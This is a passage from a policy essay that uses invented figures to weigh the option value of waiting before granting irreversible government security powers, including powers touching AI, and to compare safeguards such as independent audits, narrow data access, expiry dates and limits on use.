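Analysts should first test a power on its original purpose alone and list other benefits separately. Otherwise, a program that has failed at its original purpose can survive because of its new uses. If legislators want a second use, they can authorize it openly, with its own estimates of benefit, cost and abuse.

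### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

The formula treats each year separately, but some decisions are hard to undo. Vermeule (2014) sets out the best case for precaution in *Constitutional Rulemaking Without a Style*, at the end of the same book, before rejecting it as a general rule. The argument is that once officials have abused a power "it may be too late," and in the extreme case abuses "immunize themselves from correction." For instance, a leader who uses surveillance to win elections can then appoint the judges who are supposed to stop it. *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of the book, expresses strong doubt that more flexible constitutional rules would handle such risks better.

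When a decision is irreversible and better information is coming, waiting has value in itself. Suppose legislators are considering a power that would last ten years. The threat has a 50% chance of being serious, in which case the power would bring a net benefit of $3 billion a year. If the threat is minor, the power would do $2 billion of net harm a year. Legislators will learn which is true after one year. The table compares their choices, again using invented figures and ignoring interest.

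| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Grant now, with no way to withdraw it | 0.5 × $30 billion − 0.5 × $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Wait a year, then grant it only if the threat is serious | 0.5 × $27 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Grant now, and withdraw it after a year if the threat is minor | 0.5 × $30 billion − 0.5 × $2 billion | $14 billion |

The irrevocable power passes an ordinary cost-benefit test because its net benefit of $5 billion is positive, but waiting is worth $8.5 billion more. If legislators can reliably withdraw the power, granting it immediately is slightly better than waiting.

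Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the model is "beyond anyone's power to withdraw," according to an article on Just Security. The first year of protection might then be worth far more than $3 billion. In this example, if that year is worth more than $20 billion when the threat is serious, granting even the irrevocable power immediately is better than waiting.

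Waiting also helps only if legislators learn something in the meantime. In an interview summarized by Wiblin, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued for waiting until the problem is clearer before regulating, because early rules are hard to change and could cause the outcomes they were meant to prevent. Ball opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety, but supports SB 53, the state's reporting law. These positions are consistent, because reports can give legislators the information that makes waiting worthwhile.

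### Do safeguards pay for themselves?

Legislators can often add safeguards that reduce the risk of abuse instead of rejecting a power. Each safeguard has its own break-even test, and is worth adding if it reduces q × A by more than its own cost plus the security benefit lost because r is lower.

The power with a $2 billion benefit and a $1 billion cost could also cause a $5 trillion loss if abused. If q is 0.03% a year, the expected loss from abuse is $1.5 billion a year, so the power's total expected cost exceeds its benefit by $500 million a year. The table uses invented figures to show what each of four safeguards might do on its own.

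| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Expected abuse avoided | Security benefit lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | $40 million | $600 million | $20 million | $540 million |
| Narrow data access | $50 million | $450 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Expiry date | $10 million | $300 million | $100 million | $190 million |
| Limits on use | $5 million | $150 million | $200 million | −$55 million |

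**Independent audits** make it more likely that someone discovers abuse in time to correct it. They work only if the auditors can see secret records and don't depend on the officials they check. People who want to abuse a power also want to ignore the rules against it, so Madison proposed giving rival institutions their own reasons to resist one another. An auditor who reports to Congress has more reason to resist a president than an auditor the president can fire.

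**Narrow data access** lowers q because officials can't misuse records they don't have, and lowers A because each leak or misuse reveals less. But investigators may miss a pattern that a fuller record would have shown.

Splitting data and authority among several bodies can reduce the risk that a power is repurposed, but it doesn't always. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, recommended distributing power over AI security between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outsiders. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of six surveillance, policing and military systems, found that fragmented systems can also support authoritarian control, and can escape oversight because no single body is responsible for them. Legislators who divide a power should therefore make sure someone can still inspect all of it.

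**An expiry date**, like the seven-year limit in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, shortens the period of abuse and forces supporters to win a new vote. Hamilton doubted such limits because he predicted that a government allowed to keep an army only during emergencies would keep deciding that the emergency wasn't over. A ruler who already controls the legislature can also win the renewal vote, so an expiry date protects better against ordinary misuse than against entrenched rule.

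**Limits on use** are easy to write but also easy to evade. Vermeule observed that in a crisis, judges fear the consequences of blocking the government and tend to find that even a vague statute authorizes what the government wants to do. A list of specific permitted uses would be harder to stretch than a word like "relevant," but it would also rule out some legitimate uses that nobody had foreseen. Davidson suggested a more durable limit for governments that rely on AI, which is to build the systems to refuse illegal orders. People would first have to agree on what those systems should refuse, and Dwarkesh thought it very dangerous to let the government decide what values AI has.

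The gains in the table can't be added together, because two safeguards may prevent the same abuse. Suppose each safeguard removes the same percentage of the remaining risk and benefit as it would if used alone. The audit alone turns the $500 million yearly loss into a gain of $40 million, and adding the expiry date raises the gain to $111 million. Adding narrow data access then lowers it to $89 million, because the little abuse it still prevents is worth less than the benefit it removes.

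The choice of safeguards also depends on the original estimate of q. If the chance of abuse starts at 0.01% instead of 0.03%, the expected loss from abuse is $500 million, and the power passes the break-even test without any safeguards. Only the audit would still be worth adding, because an expiry date would avoid $100 million of expected loss at a total cost of $110 million, and narrow data access would avoid $150 million at a cost of $250 million.
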